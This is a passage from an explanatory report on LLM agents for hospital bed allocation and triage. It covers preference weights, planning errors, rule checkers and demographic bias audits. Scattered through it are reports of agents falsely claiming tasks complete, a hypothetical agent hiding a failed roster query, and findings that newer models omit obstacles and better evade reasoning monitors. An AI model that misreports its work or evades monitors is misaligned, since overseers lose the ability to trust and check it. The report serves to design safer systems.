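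Without a clinic description, the intake agent at first gave waiting 14 percentage points more weight than the other two agents did. After the agents exchanged scores, it gave waiting 3 points less weight than they did, although it was instructed to stay faithful to its role and not to move merely to create consensus. The exchange didn't reliably produce agreement either. In the overtime condition, the agents' weights ended up about twice as far apart as they had started, but the differences no longer matched the interests the agents were supposed to represent.

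A manager reading the transcripts might not notice this. In the second and third rounds, 96% of valid replies cited another agent's argument, but when the researchers lengthened the displayed wait, only 9% of replies listed the wait among the facts used.

The discussion also changed the schedule. Boresta and colleagues applied the weights to a 300-minute session with seven patients. With the agents' first scores for a normal clinic, the best schedule made patients wait 86 minutes in total and let the doctor finish on time. With the scores from either kind of discussion, the best schedule cut total waiting to 23 minutes but left the doctor idle for 25 minutes and working 16 minutes late. Either schedule might be right for a real clinic, but the agents received no new information about the clinic before changing their scores.

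Larger models have a related problem, which is that they can drop important facts during group discussion. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, gave agents different facts and opposing positions on news issues and everyday moral disputes. The agents ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 or Qwen 3.5. After three rounds of discussion, between 22% and 72% of the important facts no longer appeared in any agent's answer. On the news issues, GPT-4.1 agents dropped 68% of them in open discussion but only 19% when they wrote three rounds without seeing each other's answers. Telling the agents to be stubborn kept their positions apart but did little to preserve the facts. These figures may overstate the loss, because an agent may still retain a fact it no longer mentions. For a team of agents representing patients, doctors and managers, the safer design is to collect their scores separately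 and average them.

### Weights inferred from choices

People often find it easier to choose between two concrete plans than to state a weight, and the ED experiment tried this with agents. Agents running on Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B took the perspective of patients, physicians or operations staff. They chose between pairs of the eleven opening plans, whose waiting times came from an earlier simulation of an ED. Each pair appeared in both orders. The researchers used 24 pairs to fit the formula

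log-odds of choosing the plan with the shorter wait = a × (its advantage on waiting) − b × (its extra opening hours) + g × (order)

where order is +1 if that plan came first and −1 if it came second. The implied weight on waiting is a / (a + b). They then checked whether the formula predicted choices on the other 31 pairs better than order alone did. Five extra pairs, also shown in both orders, included one plan that was better on both measures.

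| Model and role | Same choice in both orders | Chose the first plan listed | Chose the plan better on both measures | Waiting and hours improved prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, patient | 26% | 87% | 7 of 10 | Not clearly |
| 9B, physician | 19% | 90% | 9 of 10 | Not clearly |
| 9B, operations | 23% | 85% | 8 of 10 | Not clearly |
| 27B, patient | 35% | 82% | 10 of 10 | Yes |
| 27B, physician | 29% | 82% | 10 of 10 | Not clearly |
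| 27B, operations | 61% | 69% | 10 of 10 | Yes |

An agent with firm preferences would choose the first plan listed exactly half the time. Random variation explains some of the inconsistency, but probably not most of it, because agents that saw the same pair again in the same order repeated their choice 75% to 90% of the time. A hospital that tested only whether the system repeats its choices could therefore mistakenly conclude that these agents had stable priorities. The smaller model made six mistakes on the extra pairs, all when the better plan was listed second.

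The larger model reliably chose the better plan when one was plainly better, but the order of the plans still influenced its choice when they involved a trade-off. Its estimated weights on waiting were 0.75 for the patient agent, 0.72 for the physician and 0.64 for operations. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the experiment does not establish that the three roles had different priorities.

These are small models, and for the ED experiment the researchers switched off "thinking" mode, in which a model reasons at length before it answers. Neither experiment put the same questions to real patients, doctors or managers. An agent could pass every check and still have stable priorities that no one in the hospital shares.

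### Choosing when the weight is uncertain

If the right weight is uncertain, a hospital can look for a plan that performs reasonably well across a range of weights. With robust optimisation, it finds each plan's worst (highest) score anywhere in the range and picks the plan whose worst score is lowest. Suppose the weight on waiting could be anything from 0 to 1. Option A's worst score is 0.62, when only opening hours count, and option B's is 0.60, when only waiting counts, so the robust choice is B. At the average weight of 0.5, the hospital would instead choose A, which scores 0.48 compared with 0.51 for B.

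Boresta and colleagues compared the plans selected using the robust method with those selected using average weights. The plans differed in 10 of 16 outpatient comparisons and 5 of 6 ED comparisons. For the larger model's patient agent, using the average weight led to a plan with 74 opening hours and a wait of 87.8 minutes, while the robust method led to one with 56 hours and a wait of 88.9 minutes. How the researchers handled uncertainty about the weight therefore changed staffing by 18 hours a week.

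The ED count depends on which weight the robust choice is compared with. It uses the average weight from refitting the formula to simulated choices. If the comparison uses the weight that best fitted the agents' actual choices instead, the robust method changes the decision in only three of the six cases, all with the smaller model. A small difference in weight can change the plan. For the larger model's operations agent, the best-fitting weight was 0.645 and the average weight was 0.662. The preferred plan changes at 0.658, so the two weights lead to plans that differ by eight opening hours.

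A robust method can't make up for poor evidence about preferences. For the smaller model's patient and physician agents, the plausible range of weights ran from 0 to 1, so the method would have selected the same plan even if the researchers had never consulted them. In both cases it selected one of the four plans that could not be chosen with any fixed weight. The method also guards only against weights inside the range, so if all the agents give waiting time too little weight, the robust plan will reflect that error.

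### Tests on stronger models

When a question has a right answer, the order of the options affects stronger models much less than weaker ones. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answer to exam questions between positions A and D. In English, averaged over four ways of prompting, the smallest model's accuracy varied by 20.7 percentage points between positions, and GPT-5.2's varied by 4.4. Models that reasoned at length before answering were almost unaffected.

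The evidence on how models make trade-offs is less reassuring. In *Do language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, which of two moral violations was worse. They built six sets of comparisons for each model and looked for a ranking in each set. Reversing the order within the pairs changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of the 30 sets. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, with no change in three of its six sets. When they averaged each model's answers, four of the five models appeared to share nearly the same ranking, but for three of those four, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the model's individual sets. A hospital that averaged its agents' answers could be misled in the same way.

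Language models can choose inconsistently even when the order of the options stays the same. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) held the prompt and the order fixed and, in every combination of model and dataset it tested, found patterns of choice that no single set of preferences could explain. A formula with one weight would describe such choices badly. However, *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) found little or no order effect in GPT-4o's consumer choices, although smaller models often preferred the first option.

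Wasson and colleagues had to switch reasoning off because their method reads the probabilities of the first word of the answer. Models that can write out an answer seem more consistent. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 leading models 50 clinical dilemmas, ten times each, and let them answer freely. Eleven of the models gave the same recommendation all ten times in at least half of the cases. The 25 physicians who answered the same questions were much more divided. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of them chose the same option. A model's answers varied no more on the cases that divided the physicians than on the others.

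Consistency of this kind would make the weights stable but would not settle whose priorities they should reflect. Most of the models' priorities fell within the range of the physicians', but the models differed from one another, so a hospital that changed supplier might unintentionally change its priorities. If every hospital used the same model, they would also all apply one set of priorities where doctors now differ.

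Role instructions may not fix this either. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 208 dilemmas and found that they generally preferred to share resources equally, even when one patient's need was greater. The models favoured justice most when a committee was deciding. They gave more weight to the patient's benefit when a clinician was deciding, and to the patient's wishes when the patient was. Each case came with its own decision-maker, so other differences between cases may explain some of this shift. If the decision-maker's role did cause it, naming an agent "operations" or "patient" brings in the model's assumptions about such people, which may not match the views of anyone at the hospital.

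### Weights fixed by accountable people

Alternatively, people can set the weights for waiting time, workload and cost in advance. These weights are a policy on who waits and how much the hospital will spend to prevent it, so the people who control the staffing budget and answer for the results should set them. Staff can then check any allocation against the written weights, and the same plan gets the same score regardless of the order in which the options are presented.

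Hospitals and health services have set similar balances without LLMs. In *Improving performances of the emergency department using discrete event simulation*, doctors, managers and other professionals used the Delphi method, a structured way of collecting expert opinion over several rounds, to decide how busy an ED's resources should be. They chose 70% for staff and 75% for equipment because full use would lengthen waits. *Evaluating an integrated care pathway for frail elderly patients in Norway* inferred weights from the choices of 777 people in five groups. All five gave the most weight to enjoyment of life and little to cost, though the weight on cost ranged from 1.7% among patients' partners to 6.0% among those who pay for care.

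People can disagree far more than that. *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA) Models in Health Technology Assessment of Orphan Drugs* describes a workshop where small groups divided 100 points among five criteria for judging medicines. One group gave therapeutic effect 5 points and another gave it 60. On a Catalan committee that assesses early access to medicines, the patient representative gave severity and urgency more weight than anyone else, and *Early Access to Medicines* concludes that the make-up of such a committee is critical. If a hospital lets three managers set the weights, the weights will reflect what those managers value.

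Even when accountable people set priorities, others may have no way to challenge them. According to *Public involvement in the priority setting activities*, Ontario's programme to reduce waiting times had no formal appeals mechanism and did not formally evaluate whether its priorities were fair. An ED would need to say who may challenge the weight given to waiting time, workload or cost, and how soon that weight must then be reviewed.

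Fixed weights also have a practical drawback, because the right balance on a quiet day may be wrong when ambulances are queuing outside. Asking patients, doctors and managers about every situation would be slow. The best argument for LLM agents is that they can produce weights for any situation on demand, and their first answers in the outpatient experiment moved in sensible directions. A hospital could get part of this benefit by approving two or three sets of weights beforehand, along with the conditions that trigger each one.

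Some decisions don't need weights. A hospital rarely changes the opening hours of a minor injuries unit, so its managers can compare all eleven plans in minutes and hours and pick one. They could then choose a compromise that a weighted sum would miss. But a bed allocation system may have to choose every few minutes through the night, so someone must set the balance before the shift begins.

Boresta and colleagues recommend that future studies give agents and human stakeholders the same tasks. For the ED experiment, a panel of staff and patients would compare the 55 pairs of plans, seeing each pair in both orders because order affects people's moral judgements too. If the agents' choices matched the panel's, a hospital would have some reason to let the agents suggest weights for situations the panel had not considered.

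## Errors in tracking the department, planning and coordination

Agreed weights don't help if the system has the wrong information about which beds are clean. Mistakes can occur at any point in the decision cycle, and where they occur determines which check would catch them. The four patients waiting at 2 a.m. can illustrate most of these mistakes.

### Wrong information about the department

Suppose the bed board shows the respiratory side room as free because its last patient left at 1.30, but nobody has cleaned it. The bed manager accepts the agent's recommendation to use the room, a porter takes a woman with fever upstairs, and she waits in a ward corridor where she may infect other people. If the system records when it read each item and when staff last updated it, ordinary code can reject anything older than a set limit. This check won't catch the error if someone marked the wrong room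 clean five minutes ago, so the ward should also confirm that the room is ready before the porter sets off.

Software can mistake missing data for a reassuring result. For example, it may read a blank isolation box as "no isolation needed" when nobody has assessed the patient. The system should store "unknown" as a separate value, and either ask the triage nurse or plan for isolation until it has an answer.

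A language model can also introduce errors when it reads the notes. It might record that the woman herself had influenza last week and has recovered, or report a negative swab result that the laboratory never issued. Either mistake could put her in the four-bed bay with three other patients. Code can require the model to quote the exact words behind each fact and check that they appear in the record. This would catch the invented swab result, but not a misreading of words that are in the record.

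LLM agents may draw wrong conclusions much more often than they copy information wrongly. *H-AdminSim* (Lee, Son and Choi, 2026) simulated outpatient services in which LLM agents play both the patients and the administrative staff. At the largest simulated hospitals, staff agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash recorded personal details wrongly for 4 of 5,052 patients but chose the wrong department for 729 (14.4%). Some of these were hard cases, because all nine departments were branches of internal medicine and patients without an earlier diagnosis described only their symptoms. Longer conversations reduced the errors. A system that reads finished triage notes can't question the patient, so it needs a way to send questions back to the nurse.

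### Plans that break a hard constraint

Even with perfect information, an agent can propose an action the rules forbid, such as admitting a patient to a dirty bed. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues measured how often this happens in a test hospital with six possible actions: admit, transfer, discharge, clean a bed, block a bed and unblock a bed. A patient can go only into a free, clean, unblocked bed on the right ward, and it must be an isolation bed if the patient needs isolation. Every transfer or discharge leaves a dirty bed behind.

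The models received the rules and the starting position in plain English. The researchers also wrote both in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), a formal language that states exactly when each action is allowed and what it changes. Only a checker received this version, which it used to follow each plan action by action. If a plan discharged a patient and then admitted someone else to the same bed without cleaning it, the checker would reject the plan at the admission.

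The hospital was one of five domains, each with eight solvable tasks and two impossible ones. The researchers ran GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini 2.0 models through 1,800 attempts. In some attempts, the model wrote the whole plan in advance. In others, an agent took one action at a time and could look up the current state at any point, but a single forbidden action ended the attempt.

| Result, averaged over models and methods | Hospital | All five domains |
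|---|---|---|
| Whole plan first: solvable tasks solved | 27.6% | 38.0% |
| Whole plan first: every action allowed | 28.1% | 43.5% |
| One action at a time: solvable tasks solved | 11.5% | 21.0% |
| One action at a time: every action allowed | 21.9% | 33.3% |
| Whole plan first: impossible tasks recognised | 14.6% | 9.2% |
| One action at a time: impossible tasks recognised | 20.8% | 8.3% |

The best combination of model and method solved half of the hospital tasks when it planned ahead and a quarter when it acted step by step. The hospital was the hardest of the five domains for complete plans. Nearly all the plans that followed the hospital's rules also reached the goal, so the difficulty was in following the rules.

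Agents that acted step by step should have done at least as well as the planners, because they could have read the whole task, written a plan and then carried it out. Their instructions advised them to check the state when unsure, but across the five domains they averaged only 0.5 checks per attempt, compared with 5.8 actions. Too few checks can't be the whole explanation, since the planners made none. The researchers think it more likely that agents commit to single actions before they have a complete plan.

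An agent ended an attempt by declaring that it had reached the goal, and these declarations were often wrong too. For the simplest agent design, the published results imply about 52 declarations in 160 attempts at solvable tasks, and the checker found about 15 of them false. A hospital that counted completed tasks from the agents' declarations would have overstated the total by about 40%.

The systems also rarely concluded that a task was impossible. They recognised 32 of 360 impossible cases and wrongly gave up on one of 1,440 solvable ones. In an ED, "no suitable bed" is often the right answer, as it is for the man with chest pain. An agent that always finds a bed might send him to one without a monitor when it should have told the site matron that the hospital had no monitored beds left.

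These error rates are out of date because the researchers deliberately chose models not trained to reason at length, and current models are far stronger. ChatGPT 5.4 broke no rules in the final radiotherapy evaluation, although a checker had already screened its schedules. A hospital would need a checker with any model that sometimes proposes a forbidden action, and running one takes almost no computing power.

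### Failed actions and incomplete reports

In the test hospital, a request to clean a bed always succeeds immediately. In a real hospital, the system would send the request to the cleaning team's software, which might not respond. If the agent treats a missing response as success, it logs the request, but nobody comes and the room stays empty while patients wait. After every request or booking, code should therefore check that the new record is in the receiving system and alert a person if it isn't. Code should also check whether queries failed, because an empty list of free beds may mean that the hospital is full or that the query failed.

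An agent can also use the wrong tool, or none. At the largest hospitals in their simulation, Lee and colleagues found that GPT-5 Nano called the wrong scheduling tool for 231 of 5,052 new appointments, while Gemini 2.5 Flash never did. When an agent judged no tool fitted the request, it worked out the appointment itself. GPT-5 Mini did this 47 times and got 20 wrong. Its overall success rate at those hospitals was still 97%, so a hospital looking only at that figure would miss how badly the model handled unusual requests.

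Staff who rely on an agent's summary learn about such a failure only if the summary includes it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than their predecessor did. They scored about the same on most other alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

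In the 2 a.m. example, suppose the staffing agent can't open the surgical ward's roster and uses yesterday's instead. It reports that the ward can lend a nurse and doesn't mention the failed query. The matron agrees, but two of the ward's nurses have called in sick, so the loan leaves it short.

Reading the agent's written reasoning might reveal the problem, but a hospital shouldn't depend on it. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) also reports from OpenAI's safety documentation that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The log of tool calls is a sounder basis for checking. Ordinary code can print every failed call beside the recommendation without an LLM's help. It should also compare the log with a list of data the agent must read, such as tonight's roster for any ward that might lend a nurse,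 because a call the agent never made leaves no error message.

### Several agents and the same beds

Suppose one agent finds beds for ED patients and another finds beds for patients ready to leave intensive care. Both read that the same side room is free, and each assigns it to a different patient. Each plan passes the rule checker because the room is free when the checker runs. Both patients arrive, the ward has to turn one away, and someone else may already be in the space that patient left.

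Databases have a standard way to prevent two agents from booking the same bed. Each bed record carries a version number, say 41, and a booking succeeds only if the number hasn't changed since the agent read it. The first booking changes the number to 42. The second booking still refers to 41, so the database rejects it and the agent has to read the board again. This works only if staff book through the same database, since promising a bed over the telephone doesn't change the number. How often agents would make conflicting bookings in practice is unknown. Lee and colleagues' simulation handles one patient at a time, and each task in the formal planning study has a single agent.

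Agents can also agree and all be wrong. If the state summary leaves out the husband's influenza, their agreement that the woman needs no isolation looks like confirmation to the coordinator. Suppose an agent reading the triage note overlooks the influenza one time in ten. If three agents read the note separately and their errors are independent, all three overlook it one time in a thousand. If one agent writes the summary and the others rely on it, all three miss the influenza one time in ten. For agents running on the same model, the rate would probably be between these two, because they tend to overlook the same things.

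The coordinator should store the source of each fact and count several messages based on one summary as a single piece of evidence. A separate check of the original notes would be more useful than another opinion on the plan. In the formal planning study, agents with a critic recognised none of 40 impossible tasks, while agents without one recognised five. The critic also used up the limited number of steps, so 15.0% of attempts at solvable tasks ran out, compared with 0.6% without it.

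Frequent replanning can also make the recommendations unstable. Suppose the matron has kept her nurse, so the side room is the only open bed, and no cleaner can get to it before 6 a.m. Under the earlier scoring formula, at 3.30 a.m. the woman with fever has 13 points and the woman with dementia has 12.5. The system recalculates every five minutes. If an agent rereads the triage note each time and grades the woman with fever as level 2 on one reading and level 3 on the next, her score alternates between 13 and 6.5. The patient recommended for the room then changes every five minutes. Nurses would prepare one woman for the move, then the other, and soon stop paying attention to the recommendations.

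A hospital can detect this by counting how often the system reverses itself in a shift. The system could prevent it by changing a plan only if the new one is better by some margin, such as 2 points. The margin would also delay some changes. With steady grades, the woman with fever would overtake the woman with dementia at 3 a.m., but the system wouldn't switch until 5 a.m., when her lead reached 2 points. A real change in a patient's condition should override the margin, and once a porter has set off, only a person should be able to reverse the move.

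### How small errors add up

Suppose one decision cycle takes 20 steps, such as reading a note or counting a ward's nurses, and each step is right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole cycle is right is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

so about 18% of cycles contain an error. At one cycle every five minutes, that is about 52 faulty cycles a day. For 99% of cycles to be free of errors, each step would have to be right 99.95% of the time.

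Real errors are rarely independent. A bed board that has stopped updating, for example, may cause errors in every step that uses it. If each of the 20 steps is 99% reliable, the share of fully correct cycles can range from 80%, when no two errors ever fall in the same cycle, to 99%, when all the steps fail together or not at all and the other 1% of cycles are wrong from start to finish. The 82% figure, which assumes independent errors, is therefore close to the worst case. A single percentage also leaves out severity, since one cycle with 20 errors may do more harm than 20 cycles with one small error each.

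Recovery makes a larger difference. Suppose code catches nine errors in ten as they happen, and the system then repeats the step once, with the same 99% chance of success. The failure rate per step falls from 1% to about 0.11%, and about 98% of cycles are correct, leaving about six faulty cycles a day instead of 52. This calculation assumes that the second try is independent of the first. An agent that consults the same bed board after it has stopped updating will repeat its mistake. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues could not measure recovery because any forbidden action ended the attempt. They leave open whether agents would recover if a checker blocked the action and let them continue.

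Their results also suggest that the number of steps matters less than the formula implies. Parcel-delivery tasks needed between 9 and 63 actions, and models that planned ahead solved 30.2% of them. Hospital tasks needed at most 11 actions, and the same models solved 27.6% of them. Some steps are much harder than others, so a hospital would learn more by measuring the error rate for each kind of step than by applying an average rate to every step.

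### What a rule checker can and cannot stop

If the hospital's recorded state and the rules are both correct, a rule checker will reject every plan that puts an infectious patient in an open bay or gives a nurse more than eight patients, however persuasive the agent's explanation. A solver can also prove that no acceptable plan exists, which the site matron needs to know before deciding whether to open more beds.

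The checker tests a plan against the recorded state of the department, so a plan based on wrong records can still pass. This happens if the bed board shows a dirty side room as clean and the plan uses it, or if the LLM missed that a woman with fever has influenza and the plan puts her in a shared bay. Code can recheck a booking against fresh data just before it goes through, which catches errors that staff have corrected since the first check, but not a fact that is still wrong in every record.

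The checker's rules may be incomplete. In the test hospital, the only condition for discharging a patient is that the patient is in the bed. Unless a task's goal ruled it out, the checker would accept a plan that freed a bed by sending home someone who still needed oxygen. A real hospital would add a rule that a doctor must have signed the discharge. Other rules are harder to identify, because experienced nurses follow many that nobody has written down.

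Some plans break no rules but are still wrong. Lee and colleagues tested each booking's format first, then checked for clashes, then its length, and finally whether it matched the patient's request. At the largest hospitals, the three models made a total of 682 scheduling errors. In 518 of these, or about three-quarters, the booking failed only the final test because the doctor, date or time didn't match the request, so a checker limited to the earlier tests would have missed them.

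The equivalent in the ED would be a plan that gives the bay bed to the woman with the infected leg while the woman with dementia, who has waited three hours longer, stays where she is. The hospital could catch this by running a solver or the two-line priority rule on the same data and asking the bed manager to look at any plan that differs. That comparison still relies on the bed board, and someone has to walk round the wards and check the board against the rooms to find out how often it is wrong. If 2% of the beds it shows as free aren't ready, even a planner that makes no mistakes will send about one patient in fifty to a bed that isn't ready.

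## Unequal and unstable priorities between patients

A rule checker cannot tell from a single plan whether a patient's sex affected the agent's choice. If a man and a woman with the same chest pain symptoms both need the next monitored bed, the checker would accept a plan that gives it to either of them. Detecting an effect of sex requires running the system twice on the same case, changing only the patient's sex.

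### Changing one detail at a time

In counterfactual testing, researchers take a case, change one attribute that should not affect urgency, such as sex or insurance status, and compare the LLM's answers to the two versions. Because the illness is the same in both, real differences in health between groups can't explain a difference in the answers.

Suppose a hospital tests 1,000 pairs, each with a male and a female version, and 120 pairs get two different acuity levels, a flip rate of 12%. If the female version is rated less urgent in 80 of those pairs and the male version in 40, the ratio is 2 to 1 and the net gap is (80 − 40) / 1,000, or 4 percentage points against women. If the split is 60 to 60, the flip rate is still 12% but the net gap is zero. The direction of a flip also matters for safety. If the original level was right, a less urgent one is undertriage, which may delay treatment,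 and a more urgent one is overtriage, which may take a bed or a nurse from someone else.

A difference of one level can decide who gets a bed. Under the scoring formula from the 2 a.m. example, the man with chest pain has 4 points because he is at level 2 and has waited two hours. If a monitored bed opens and the only other patient who needs it has 3 points, after waiting three hours at level 3, the man gets it. But if the system grades the same record at level 3 when it carries a woman's name, she has 2 points and keeps waiting while the other patient gets the bed.

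The tester should also submit some cases twice, unchanged, to measure random variation. In other cases, the tester should add a detail that ought to raise urgency, such as a seizure, because otherwise a model that ignored all new information would pass. Testing bed choices takes more care than testing acuity levels because changing a patient from female to male also rules out the women's bay. The test should therefore offer beds that either version of the patient could use.

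### Gender in adult triage

Young and Matthews (2026) ran this test on five models in *EQUITRIAGE*, using 9,346 pairs built from ED records at a Boston hospital. The records contain no names, so the researchers added a first name to each and swapped name and gender together. They repeated the test with an instruction to ignore demographics, and again with name, age and gender removed. The net gaps below are calculated from their flip rates and ratios.

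| Model | Flip rate | Female version less urgent, per male version less urgent | Net gap against women (points) | Flip rate when told to ignore demographics | Flip rate with name, age and gender removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 4.4 | 11.3% | 11.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 1.7 | 11.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 0.5 | 38.1% | 4.8% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | −0.5 | 34.3% | 13.5% |
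| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | −1.8 | 48.9% | 63.5% |

In the last column, name, age and gender are removed, so the two versions of a case should be almost identical. Nemotron's 63.5% flip rate there can hardly be a reaction to gender. It is probably random variation, which Young and Matthews measured directly only for Gemini (0.4% of 499 repeated cases). The flip rates for Nemotron, DeepSeek and Mistral are therefore weak evidence about the effect of gender, though it would also be unfair for a patient's urgency rating to depend on chance.

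The ratios are better evidence, because random variation should affect both versions equally. DeepSeek's ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.00 when the identifying details were removed. Its gap was widest for chest pain, where it rated the female version less urgent in 91 pairs and the male version less urgent in 10. Gemini's ratio for chest pain was 4.83.

Removing the demographic details also removes useful information, since age is medically relevant. Without them, DeepSeek matched the nurse's level in 31.5% of cases, down from 36.4%. Instructing the models to ignore demographics did not reliably help, and the flip rates of two models roughly tripled or quadrupled.

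None of the five models was designed to reason at length, and current models are much stronger. The cases also left out things a triage nurse would notice, such as how hard the patient is working to breathe. The results show that a hospital would have to test the exact model and prompt it plans to use, but they don't predict how a current system would behave.

### Arrival mode, past visits and crowding

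An allocation system reads much more than names. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, tested ten models on 352 real visits to a children's ED. Each model first graded the clinical case alone, then graded it again with one added phrase about the child's background or the state of the department. The prompt told the models to ignore such information. For each case, the researchers calculated

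shift = level with the phrase − level without it

so a positive shift means less urgent. They dropped one model from the comparison because it gave the same answer in all five repeat runs for only 3.7% of cases.

Larger models were not more consistent. Across all the phrases, GPT-OSS-120B changed its answer 40.8% of the time, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B did so 16.0% of the time. A version of Qwen that the researchers had trained further on triage cases changed 5.3% of its answers. This version still responded to real warning signs, and raised the urgency of every case when the researchers added an active seizure.

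The trained model's answers changed as follows:

| Added phrase | Became less urgent | Became more urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance, with advance notice | 6.3% | 4.3% |
| Private vehicle | 7.1% | 1.7% |
| Several recent ED visits for similar complaints | 5.1% | 2.0% |
| No ED visits in six months | 6.3% | 0.3% |
| Overcrowded department | 6.0% | 2.6% |
| Quiet department | 9.9% | 0.3% |
| Busy night or weekend | 10.5% | 2.8% |
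| Weekday daytime | 6.5% | 0.9% |

Every phrase, even a harmless one, lowered urgency more often than it raised it, so the useful comparison is between opposite phrases. The model downgraded more children when the text described the department as quiet than when it described it as overcrowded. However, it also downgraded more when the text mentioned a busy night than when it mentioned a weekday, which Aljohani and colleagues consider a potential concern. Advance notice from an ambulance crew may be evidence of severe illness, so a change in urgency in response to it is not necessarily bias. The untrained Qwen raised urgency in 27.6% of cases when this notice was included.

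An allocation system needs to know how crowded the department is to choose beds, but not to judge how ill a child is. The safer design is to grade each patient from the clinical notes alone and fix that grade before passing it to whatever chooses the beds. The trained model grades steadily, but it learned from levels that nurses had assigned, so it may consistently repeat their mistakes.

### How human triage compares

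Those mistakes are common. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, compared the levels assigned in 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Californian EDs with the care patients went on to receive. By this measure, nurses undertriaged 3.3% of patients and overtriaged 28.9%, and the triage scale picked out 66% of the critically ill. The published counts give these rates by group:

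| Group | Undertriaged | Overtriaged |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 4.0% | 34.6% |
| Hispanic patients | 3.3% | 31.0% |
| Asian patients | 3.1% | 27.8% |
| White patients | 3.1% | 26.0% |
| Women | 3.0% | 28.3% |
| Men | 3.7% | 29.7% |

These are raw rates, so differences in age and illness may explain part of the gaps. The measure of overtriage may also be biased. A patient counts as overtriaged if staff used few tests or treatments, so if doctors order too few tests for one group, its patients will appear less ill than their triage levels suggested.

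Other studies find gaps that vary with the condition and the patient's language. *Racial/Ethnic differences in emergency department triage assignment among visits for substance use* reports that Black patients had lower odds than White patients of being assigned an urgent triage level, after adjusting for other factors. Among children with behavioural health problems, *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department* found similar undertriage rates for Black, Hispanic and White patients, between 8.1% and 8.5%. The undertriage rate was 10.4% for families who preferred Spanish and 8.3% for those who preferred English.

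To test whether a patient's sex affects triage, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, trained a language model to imitate recorded triage decisions and then gave it pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's sex. The net gap against women was 1.1 points for a hospital in Bordeaux and 2.2 points for American records from the database that Young and Matthews also used. The model may have added biases of its own, and the researchers present the result as a signal in the records rather than proof of how nurses behave.

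Young and Matthews describe the bias in their models as substantially larger than an earlier estimate from this research group, but they compare ratios with percentage points. On the same measure, DeepSeek's gap is 4.4 points, about twice the American figure of 2.2. Gemini's gap of 1.7 is slightly below the American figure, and the other three models show little gap or a small one against men. The samples differ, so this ranking is rough, but it doesn't support a general claim that models are more biased than nurses.

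A fair trial would give nurses and the system the same cases and allow for honest disagreement, since there is no agreed standard for the correct priority level. Guerra-Adames and colleagues cite studies in which agreement between human experts scored between 0.61 and 0.81, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Even if nurses and the system were equally biased on average, the pattern of harm could differ. Nurses vary, so a patient may see a fairer one on the next visit, whereas a single model would apply the same bias on every shift.

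### One agent or nine

Splitting a decision between agents might remove bias, if a later agent corrects an earlier one, or make the bias harder to trace. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (Arslan, 2026) tested this in a simulated disaster where patients arrive over time and need scarce hospital beds. The patients came in matched pairs with the same illness and story but differed in one attribute, such as nationality, religion, body type or brand of phone.

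In one arrangement, a single agent assessed each patient, allocated the bed and audited its own decision. In the other, four assessors, three allocators and two auditors divided these tasks. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini. Arslan varied arrivals (steady or rising), the number of beds (five or eight) and audit capacity (one review per time step or as many as needed). Each of the eight combinations ran 12 times under each arrangement, giving 192 runs and 2,304 pairs.

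The single agent treated 79 of 1,152 pairs unequally (6.9%), and the nine agents treated 70 of 1,152 unequally (6.1%). This difference could easily be due to chance, so splitting the work had no measurable effect on bias.

It did expose more of it. The single agent objected to its own decisions less than 1% of the time, while the separate auditors flagged between 7% and 62% of decisions, depending on the policy they were checking. How much they caught depended on their capacity. The published percentages imply these counts for the nine-agent system:

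| | Unlimited reviews | One review per time step |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs treated unequally | 38 | 32 |
| Of these, reviewed | 38 | 21 |
| Reviewed and caught | 31 | 18 |
| Never flagged | 7 | 14 |

The overloaded auditors missed bias because they reviewed too few cases. They were about as accurate on the cases they saw (18 of 21, compared with 31 of 38). Arslan then reran the overloaded cases with a queue that put refusals and decisions whose reasons mentioned a protected attribute first. Coverage rose from 65.6% to 91.7%. The share of unequal pairs that nobody flagged fell from 43.8% to 20.8%, but this fall was not statistically significant. Arslan pooled the results for arrivals and bed numbers, so the study does not separate their effects.

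The counts alone do not show how well the auditors detected bias, because Arslan does not report how often they flagged pairs that received equal treatment. An auditor that flagged every pair would catch every case of bias. The study also included no pairs that were identical in every respect, so some of the unequal outcomes may reflect random variation or differences in bed availability when each patient arrived. Another limitation is that the study used an old model.

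The finding about the queue is the most useful one for a hospital. If a system makes 300 recommendations a night and the auditor has time to check only 100, the hospital should choose which 100 and report the other 200 as unchecked. The same applies to human auditors, who have less time.

### The same patients later in a conversation

A system that recalculates every five minutes can either start a new conversation each time or continue one that contains its earlier answers. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (Gibson, Crosse and colleagues, 2026) found that this choice can change which patient comes first.

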